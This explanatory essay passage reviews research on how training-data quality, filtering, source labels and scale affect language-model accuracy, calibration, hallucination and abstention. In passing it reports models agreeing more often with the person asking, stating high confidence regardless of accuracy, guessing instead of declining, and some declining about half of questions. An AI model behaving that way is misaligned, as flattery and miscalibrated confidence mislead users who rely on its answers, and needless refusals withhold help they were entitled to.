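The ranking of filters can change even when no text runs out. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, built QualityPajama, a set of 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 of them filtered and nine containing text that a model had rewritten. They trained over 2,000 models on these datasets, using each token only once per model, and fitted a scaling law to each dataset.

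The curves often crossed, so the best dataset at a small scale was not always the best at a larger one. As an invented example, suppose the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens, D, is 100/D^0.2 for one dataset and 1,000/D^0.3 for another. At 1 billion tokens, these are 1.6 and 2.0, so the first dataset is better. They are equal at 10 billion. At 100 billion, they are 0.63 and 0.50, so the second is better.

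The ranking also depended on whether model size, text or computation was the limiting factor. With roughly as much computation as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the best number of parameters differed between datasets by a factor of up to 14. Ardalani and colleagues therefore warn developers against choosing a filter based on small experiments alone.

Their own extrapolations need the same caution. The fitted floor, E, was 0.05 for one filtered dataset and 1.35 for another. A floor of 0.05 would mean a perfect model could predict ordinary text almost without error, which is very hard to believe.

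A developer can also recover useful text from rejected pages by improving the filter rather than removing it. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) applied a new filter to web text that an older quality score had placed below the top group. The filter kept 10.3% of the text just below the top group, and models trained on that text did better on reasoning and coding than models trained on the whole top group, at every computing budget tested. Mohri and colleagues would agree that standard filters discard useful text. The disagreement is over whether a more precise filter would still help when computing power is plentiful, and results at the tested budgets don't settle that.

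### A filter for truth would be different

Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. Using the voting model of learning described earlier, they work out when a filter would help:

improvement in loss = −ln(p + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the correct answer's share of the vote before filtering, and r is the chance that a wrong document passes the filter divided by the chance that a correct one does, with documents again weighted by similarity.

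In the earlier example of a misconception, 30% of the relevant documents state the truth. If wrong documents are half as likely as correct ones to pass the filter (r = 0.5), the correct share rises to 46% and the loss on the correct answer falls by 0.43 nats. If both are equally likely to pass (r = 1), the filter discards text without changing the correct share. If wrong documents are twice as likely to pass (r = 2), because the misconception tends to appear in more polished articles, the correct share falls to 18%.

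Filtering can help only a little when the web is already mostly right. In the count of astronomy documents, about 94% of those that took a side supported the correct answer, so even a perfect filter would improve the loss by only about 0.06 nats. Filtering could help far more with popular misconceptions, but only if the filter can recognise them. The reconstructed GPT-3 classifier gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, which suggests an r close to 1 for news. Using or dropping such a filter would therefore make little difference to a model's accuracy about the news.

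More computation doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves p unchanged. Such errors would barely change the loss on curated text, because that loss averages over every kind of token.

Mohri and colleagues also trained only base models, with no post-training. In the brain rot experiments, researchers further trained finished assistants on narrow sets of posts, so the two results don't contradict each other. A model trained on the whole web might be easier to correct afterwards, as the model trained partly on 4chan was during preference training. It might also have more bad habits to correct, and the loss measured before post-training can't show which effect is larger.

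## Can a model become better than the people whose text it imitates?

Even if neither the usual filters nor extra computation changes how often the web is right about a question, there are three ways a model could become more accurate than the people who wrote its training text. It could average out mistakes that people make separately, learn which sources to believe, or work out the facts that led people to write what they did. Chess experiments clearly show that averaging can work, but averaging also makes a widely shared misconception more likely to appear in the model's answers. The other two methods avoid this problem only if something leads the model to answer as its better sources would.

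### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of chess games. The games came from Lichess, a website where people of all abilities play. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. The models received only the moves and the result of each game, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

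To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three of its strength settings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always choose its most likely move, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should win well over 90% of their games, counting a draw as half a win.

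The likely explanation is that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways. A model that predicts all of them gives its highest probability to the move most of them would choose. Always playing that move is like taking a majority vote, so the model avoids blunders that only a few of the players would make.

Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than five points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish ranked highest 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

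The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its players were too alike. In common positions, the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. Presumably the better players' remaining mistakes come more from gaps in knowledge that they all share, which a vote can't fill. With three models to compare, this is only a reasonable guess.

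Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, a low temperature is necessary. If a model reproduces its writers' answers in exact proportion, its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best writer's score. They then tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved those answers too. This is weaker evidence because the test had no group of less able writers for the models to surpass.

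### When a majority vote makes things worse

The usual formula for temperature shows what the vote does to a misconception. If a model gives answer i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it chooses that answer with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the possible answers. Suppose 60% of writers give one answer and 40% give another, and the model has learned these shares exactly. At a temperature of 1 it chooses the majority answer 60% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and at 0.25 it is 84%. (The proof by Zhang and colleagues uses a slightly different formula, but with both formulas the most popular answer takes over as T approaches zero.)

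The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority is right. The table shows how often the model would give the true answer in two invented cases where only 40% of writers know the truth.

| Temperature | The other 60% share one misconception | The other 60% split evenly among 12 different errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 99.7% |

A model can be right almost every time even when most of the people it imitates are wrong, as long as they make different mistakes. If they make the same mistake, the model does worse than they do. Chess blunders mostly differ from player to player, whereas the myths in TruthfulQA are mistakes that many people share.

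A vote can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Suppose three experts each know one field perfectly and guess at random in the other two, on questions with four possible answers. Each would score 50% on a test covering all three fields equally. On any question, the right answer gets a full vote from the specialist and a quarter of a vote from each of the others, which makes 50% of the total, while each wrong answer gets about 17%. A model that always chooses the most likely answer would therefore score 100%. But if the two non-specialists share a misconception instead of guessing, the wrong answer gets two-thirds of the vote and the model chooses it.

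*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) sets out similar conditions. Averaging works if the writers' errors are uncorrelated, and pooling specialists works if they tend to write about what they know. But on the web, people who know little about vaccines write a great deal about them. Zhang and colleagues describe their own finding as "just denoising of errors", with no evidence that a model can reach solutions beyond any human expert.

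### Telling a journal from a rumour

The proof about low temperature assumes that every writer is equally likely to have written the answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model might surpass its writers without a low temperature if it gave some writers more weight than others. It would have to infer from the text who is probably writing.

In the earlier example, 30% of documents state the truth. Suppose a quarter of the documents come from careful sources, which are right 90% of the time, and the rest from careless ones, which are right 10% of the time. If the text so far contains a phrase that is 12 times as common in careful documents, the chance that the source is careful rises from 25% to 80%, and the probability of the true answer rises from 30% to 74%. Because the true answer is now the more likely one, lowering the temperature raises its probability further,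 to 89% at a temperature of 0.5.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a small neural network that learned to infer the writer of a text. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes one set of statements, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained the network to predict the text.

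The encyclopedia contradicted itself, but the network learned that each article had a single author. Halfway through an article, the network's internal activity predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the statements it wrote were ones that such an author believes.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and raising or lowering that activity changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

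These experiments show that a model can learn about authors from their plain text, but not that it learns which authors are right. Neither set of beliefs in the toy encyclopedia is truer than the other, and Andreas accepts that the network as a whole holds neither.

### Do truthful writers have something in common?

To favour the truth in general, a model would need to learn what people who are right about vaccines have in common with people who are right about tax law. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that truthful writers do have features in common, which may include a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could then learn a truthful "persona", meaning a cluster of similar writers, and apply it to new topics.

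They tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant trained on the dataset of the same name. After Alpaca had read a question but before it began to answer, a simple classifier could use its internal activity to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The predictions were better than chance but far from perfect. Alpaca's internal activity apparently contained some information, drawn from the question, about what sort of answer would follow.

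Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. On the 164 questions they had held back, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead cut it to 10%. Because the questions concern unrelated facts, the researchers argue that the training must have changed which persona the model used.

This is suggestive, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can improve on TruthfulQA just by learning to say "No", so they also tested the models on 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions. Truthful training raised the score on those questions only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. So there is better evidence that a habit of giving false answers spreads to other questions than that a habit of giving true ones does.

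Their other experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operation had two meanings, such as adding or subtracting, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Every equation began with the name of the "agent" who wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents were nearly always truthful and others nearly always untruthful. When a new agent had been truthful about three operations, the model correctly predicted that the agent would be truthful about a fourth. In another version, each agent was right about some operations and wrong about others, and the model could no longer make this inference. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the fourth operation.

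Joshi and colleagues also examined the model's internal state just before it answered. They could decode the true answer with at least 92% accuracy and the false one with at least 79%, whichever kind of agent was speaking, compared with less than 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. It seems that the model had computed both answers and that the agent's name determined which one it gave.

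But "true" was only a label in this experiment. If the researchers had swapped the labels, the training data would have looked much the same, with two groups of agents, each with its own shared beliefs. The model learned to tell the groups apart, but the experiment doesn't explain how a model could tell which group is right. On the real web, conspiracy theorists also share a style and a set of beliefs, so a model would need some other evidence that they are wrong, such as false claims being harder to reconcile with other text.

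### Learning which sources to trust

The experiments so far concern how a model answers, but a model might also learn during training to believe some sources more than others, as people do. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by giving famous people random aliases. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two meaningless tags, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did. For example, a statement with the unreliable tag might identify abc as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

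The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, using both tags but no questions. When they tested it on questions about these aliases, the model relied more on the statements with the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, although part of this growth may be because larger models contain more information about the people in the questions.

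One result doesn't fit. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with statements that had a brand-new tag than with those that had the reliable one. They could not explain the difference, which disappeared when they combined the two stages of training.

The tag on a statement could also affect the model more than whether the statement was true. In another run, where each tag was misleading for 5% of the people, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one.

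"Reliable" here means that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. On most textbook subjects, such agreement is a fair proxy for accuracy. But where most pages repeat a myth, a site that corrects it will look less reliable than one that repeats it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain credibility by supporting one another. They used only artificial data, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in ordinary pretraining.

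### Putting the source's name on the page

Developers can make this easier by telling the model where each page came from. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a label on useful text helped small models learn invented biographies. Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without labels.

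A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7%, and reached 56.7% only after training on 240 billion tokens. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but they found gains at four model sizes and with three datasets.

The labels also let them choose a source after training. With no label, the model scored 54.7% on a test of everyday knowledge. When they put the address of a trivia website before the question, it scored 60.9%, and with 4chan's address it scored 53.6%. The parameters were the same each time, so the model answered at least 6% of the questions correctly with the trivia address but not without a label. Using Wikipedia's address also made the model's writing much less toxic.

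When Gao and colleagues replaced every website name with a random string during training, the average score was just as high. The gain on tests therefore comes from information about which documents belong together, and it doesn't show that the model learned the websites' reputations. The model may also rank those groups by reliability, but Gao and colleagues offer this only as one possible explanation, and the question is still open.

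Labels need to be fairly specific to speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens of text labeled with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found a similar speed-up with finer-grained quality scores.

Labels can also do harm, because a model that is always told the source gets less practice at inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial languages. Five choices between sets of grammar rules determined how each text was built, and labels in the training data revealed none, some or all of those choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of a text without labels and counted how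 often it completed the text grammatically.

| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

The models trained with labels did about as well as the others or slightly better when the prompt was long enough, but they failed almost completely when it had only five tokens. Real web text is far less rigid than these languages, and Gao and colleagues' final stage without labels probably prevents much of the damage. Still, many people ask chatbots short questions that give few clues about what sort of source the answer should resemble.

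### What models do when sources disagree

Researchers can also test a finished model on sources that appear in its prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, which is a sensible starting point, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. A person should give little weight to hearing a rumour twice from the same place, but a claim repeated in a model's training data is usually more likely to appear there again.

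*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models, Gemma and Qwen, on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a hint from a "predictor". The prompt stated how often the predictor was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random gives no information, so a model should ignore its hint. If the predictor is right 0% of the time, the model should rule out the hinted option. Both models moved substantially towards the hint in both cases, even though the prompt gave them the information they needed to discount it.

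### Does predicting text require understanding what caused it?

The most ambitious argument for prediction is that the best way to predict text is to model whatever produced it. For example, old tide tables don't contain next year's times, but a model of the pull of the Moon and the Sun can be used to calculate them, and also to find misprints in the tables. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting well enough means understanding the reality behind the words, and that a sufficiently capable model could then work out how a person of great insight and wisdom would act, even if no such person had ever existed.

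Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can take more ability than even its smartest writer had. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The list's writer can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model predicting the line is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors, which is much harder. For very large primes, no known method is fast enough on an ordinary computer.

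Yudkowsky is right that the training task has no ceiling at human level. But we can infer little from this about how far any particular model will get, because a model that can't factor large numbers incurs only a small penalty on a rare kind of page. nost's objection that valuable abilities might barely reduce loss applies fully here.

nost also questioned whether scale had added much ability so far. On most tasks where the two could be compared, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an earlier model 500 times smaller. Either the prompts were hiding much of what GPT-3 could do, or its extra size had bought surprisingly little. Larger models are also better at guessing what a prompt is asking for, so a higher score may reflect a better guess about the task as well as more skill at it. nost's forecast that later models would not be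 smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't has aged badly. But developers trained those later models with rewards for correct answers as well as on prediction, so their success doesn't settle what prediction can do alone.

Other critics doubt that text contains enough information about the world. This follows from Bender and colleagues' argument that a model trained only on form has no access to meaning. Andreas cites Bender and Koller, and Marcus and Davis, on models that describe impossible situations or contradict themselves. In his own example, a version of GPT-3 continued a story about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died by adding that the mother "always made it for me when I was a child". A writer with a consistent picture of events would not contradict the story in this way.

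Andreas replies that a network with such failures still has models of people, though partial and unreliable ones. The review experiment supports him, since the network recovered a writer's attitude that it had never observed directly. But an attitude is easier to recover than a fact about the world, because everything the writer says expresses it.

Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome makes a recent version of the sceptical case in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026). He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models' verdicts were often similar to the people's, but their justifications drew on patterns of language, while the people cited facts, past events and experience. He concludes that a model cannot represent truth at all.

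That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A written justification is weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict, and Joshi and colleagues found that a model's internal activity carried some information about whether its answer would be true. But their classifier predicted this correctly only about 70% of the time at best, so Quattrociocchi is right that the information is unreliable.

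Sutskever has become more cautious. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that models may not generalise well enough, and that this could help explain why they do better on tests than in real use.

A model can also improve modestly on the people it imitates without discovering anything new, by combining what different writers know. If one writer says that a composer studied with a certain teacher, and another says that the teacher lived in Lyon, a model that combines the two facts can say where the composer's teacher lived, which neither writer could. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* argues that models learn to combine facts this way when their training text contains enough varied phrasing and enough examples of facts being combined. The paper does not cover the discovery of skills that none of the writers had.

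### Which writer does the model speak as?

If Sutskever is right, a large enough model can represent a wise person accurately. But to predict the rest of the web, it must also represent cranks, salesmen and students who half understood the lecture. People write sentences on flat-earth forums because of false beliefs, so a model of what causes text has to include those beliefs.

In an example Andreas gives from GPT-3, the prompt described Pat as a physicist watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, and the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt instead said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that he expected the ball to land first, and then explained why this was wrong. The model could produce either the correct physics or the mistake, and the description of Pat determined which belief it gave him.

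Sutskever suggests asking the model to respond as a wise person would. Gao and colleagues found slight evidence that a model can imitate a source that doesn't exist. They invented a suitable website name for each of their tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and the average score of the model trained with labels rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. That is a gain of only half a point from a single run, and answering trivia like an imaginary quiz site is far from wisdom.

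Another difficulty is that asking a model for wisdom may produce only proverbs and a calm tone. When a web page introduces someone as very wise, what follows is often an ordinary writer's idea of what a wise person would say. The training objective rewards the model for predicting that text, so better advice than the writer could imagine would score worse as a prediction of the page.

Most questions don't specify a writer, so a base model might answer one as if continuing a page of superstitions or a quiz that debunks them, for example. Greater scale can improve its imitation of both. Which one it imitates depends on the prompt, or on further training that makes one kind of writer the default.

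## Which kinds of judgment improve with scale?

A larger model can imitate both a careful writer and a crank more closely, so greater size doesn't necessarily improve every part of judgment. In studies comparing models of several sizes, larger ones know more and usually predict people's opinions and choices better. In some studies they are also better at estimating whether an answer is right. They are not reliably better at declining questions they can't answer, and in one model family, the larger models agreed more often with the person asking.

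A company's successive products are poor evidence on this question because they differ in size, training text and post-training at once. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Behaviour changed a lot while accuracy barely changed, and the comparison can't show why. Studies of one model family at several sizes are more informative, especially when every model learned from the same text.

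### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of four Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. They gave each model questions with lettered options and used the probability it assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option.

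To measure the error, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten equal groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often its predictions were right. The average of the ten gaps is the expected calibration error. If nine groups match perfectly and the tenth has 80% confidence but 60% accuracy, the error is two percentage points.

Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. The larger models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, and they no longer did worse than smaller ones when the prompt showed the answer options. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell significantly.

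They also had models write their own answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. Larger models were better at this, and models did better when they first saw several of their own alternative answers. Solved examples mainly corrected the overall level of confidence and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Users need that separation, because a model that is right 30% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a 30% probability, which wouldn't help them decide which answers to trust.

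Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before proposing an answer. Models trained on trivia could partly predict their success at arithmetic, programming and completing stories, but their confidence on these new tasks was poorly calibrated. Their confidence rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint. Two models of similar ability, trained on different text, were each somewhat better at predicting their own success than the other's. This suggests they had learned a little about their own knowledge as well as about which questions are hard.

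A model can't score well on these tests just by sounding modest, because the researchers compare its probabilities with an answer key. But a model can be well calibrated and still depend on its training text. In the earlier misconception example, the model with the lowest loss is badly calibrated about the truth, because it matches writers who are mostly wrong. Good calibration on exam questions probably depends on the web usually giving correct answers to them.

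Newer studies disagree about whether larger base models are better calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, counting different wordings of the same answer together. It found that base models were well calibrated at every size, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. *BaseCal* (2026) reports stronger calibration in larger base models. Its evidence is indirect, because it tested a method that uses a base model's confidence to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, and the method worked better for larger models in a family from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

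*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model's uncertainty while writing matches its loss on human-written text. The mismatch was similar at all model sizes for ordinary text but seemed to shrink with size for code. These studies don't directly contradict Kadavath and colleagues, because they measured different things, but they make it unsafe to assume that calibration always improves with size.

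### When models state their confidence in words

Users rarely see a model's internal probabilities. They see statements such as "I am 90% sure", and producing those is a separate skill. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models from several families on school science questions and TruthfulQA. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests, regardless of size.

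Calibration still improved with size, because accuracy rose towards the confidence the models already stated. If a model always states 90% confidence, its calibration error is 50 points when 40% of its answers are right and 10 points when 80% are. It has learned more facts, but its confidence still doesn't fall when an answer is likely to be wrong, so it would be overconfident again on harder questions. The study found signs of this in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, whose confidence needed almost no correction on the science questions but very strong correction on TruthfulQA.

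More capable models can be badly overconfident too. In *BAS* (2026), models' confidence on SimpleQA was typically off by 60 to 90 percentage points before correction. The researchers then measured how often each model was right at each level of confidence, using a sample of questions with known answers. Adjusting the confidence to match cut the error to a few points. This correction is easy and useful, but it only works if the sample resembles the questions people will ask.

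### Why accurate text still leaves errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a model trained only on true statements would make some false ones. Their main example is birthdays. Einstein's appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and many people's never appear. No pattern connects a name with a date, so a model that has not learned a particular birthday can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

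A base model will sometimes make such guesses because the text it learned to match normally includes sentences that give birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

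They derive this from a more general result about telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a test set that is half true statements from the training text and half random plausible errors. A model sorts them by calling a statement valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

Here V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could write, and δ measures one form of miscalibration. False statements usually far outnumber valid ones, so V/E is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. A model that misclassifies 10% of the statements would therefore write false statements at least about 20% of the time.

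A system can avoid this limit by answering only from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replying "I don't know". Such a system would predict ordinary text badly, so the result applies to base models that have learned their training text well. Kalai and colleagues stress that post-trained models need not make these errors.

More parameters can't supply a birthday that the training text never mentioned, but they may help with errors that come from a weak model. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave answers of two or three across ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

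Extra reasoning doesn't help when the model lacks the facts, though. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves that more computation at answer time cannot raise accuracy above a ceiling set by the information the model already has. If that ceiling is 30% and the model answers 90% of the questions, it must answer at least 60% of all the questions incorrectly.

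Kalai and colleagues mention errors copied from the training text as a separate cause but don't analyse them formally. Their argument therefore adds to the worry about bad text but doesn't explain popular misconceptions. An earlier version of the theory couldn't account for bad text because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, it defined a fact as anything that could appear in the documents. Under that definition, a myth that people often repeat would have counted as true.

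### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

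They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs nine points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would then score −3 on average, so the model should decline.

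The ranking of the two OpenAI models depends on how errors are scored. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly ahead. If each error lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Accuracy rankings can therefore favour a model that makes almost three times as many errors, though this doesn't prove that such rankings cause developers to train models that guess.

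### Fewer unanswered questions, more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The models included nine pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, which let the researchers examine size and post-training separately.

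Larger base models gave more correct answers than smaller ones, but also considerably more incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions. Post-trained models avoided even fewer and gave more incorrect answers than base models. Avoidance also rarely rose in step with difficulty, as it should in a model that can detect its limits. For most models and tasks, harder questions mainly led to more errors.

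Most of the small base models' "avoidant" responses were text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Like the smallest models on TruthfulQA, these models were failing to answer rather than being prudent, so the result does not show that larger models lost an ability to admit ignorance. When post-trained models avoided a question, they more often gave lack of knowledge as the reason, which Zhou and colleagues count as an improvement.

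The errors still matter to users, who may find a plausible wrong answer harder to dismiss than gibberish. In a separate study, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones as correct. They were reliable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams. Users also could not avoid errors by asking only easy questions, because the models still failed some of those. GPT-4 improved mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

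These models date from 2023 or earlier. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1, but hand-picked examples can't show how often the failures occur. Later tests that count declined answers separately are more useful. One of these, *KGHaluBench* (2026), asks models to describe people, places and other subjects. The table combines its results for two models with OpenAI's SimpleQA figures. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one.

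| Model | Test | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Wrong when not right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24 | 1 | 75 | 99 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22 | 52 | 26 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | KGHaluBench | 38.8 | 2.5 | 58.7 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KGHaluBench | 38.8 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 49 |

Models with about the same amount of knowledge differed greatly in how often they answered wrongly, and Gemma and Llama are also nearly the same size. Scale therefore doesn't make the trend that Zhou and colleagues found inevitable, and developers can apparently reverse it. These models have newer successors, so the percentages don't describe the chatbots of late 2026.

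Other comparisons suggest that a model's size has little to do with whether it declines questions it can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger open-weight models answered more factual questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its o1 models, which reason before answering, declined more often than its GPT-4o models, and suggested that reasoning might help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly. But o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, declined only 1% of the SimpleQA questions, so reasoning alone isn't enough.

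Declining to answer can itself be a superficial habit. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to the answer options on a logic test cut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 76.5% to 54.1%. The model chose the new option 38.6% of the time, including on many questions it had previously answered correctly. The same change made almost no difference on school science questions. A test of humility therefore has to check whether the model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The KGHaluBench paper also warns that declining too often makes a model less useful, and cites GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half the questions.

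Another kind of unreliability appears only when researchers repeat a test. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a task in medical education. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed entirely on at least one other. A single test would have ranked some of these models among the best.

### Which gaps does scale close?

An average score can rise while some subjects or groups of people fall further behind. To measure this, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 base models, 85 on each of three datasets, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP of computation. They compared the error on one kind of text with the error on a baseline:

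relative error = γ × F^Δβ

F is the amount of computation, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the other text's rate. Suppose the error on one group's text starts 20% higher than on the baseline, and the rates of improvement are 0.08 for that text and 0.10 for the baseline. After a hundredfold increase in computation, both errors fall by about a third, but the gap grows from 20% to 32%.

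On MMLU, the gaps between subjects narrowed. With one dataset, humanities questions began about 29% behind science and mathematics and ended within 5%. With filtered web text from DCLM, the gap narrowed only from 21% to 12%. The humanities questions cover law and philosophy, so scale also helps with non-technical subjects, at least on exam questions. But a philosophy exam mostly tests whether a model knows what philosophers have argued, and a model that imitates textbooks well can get a good score.

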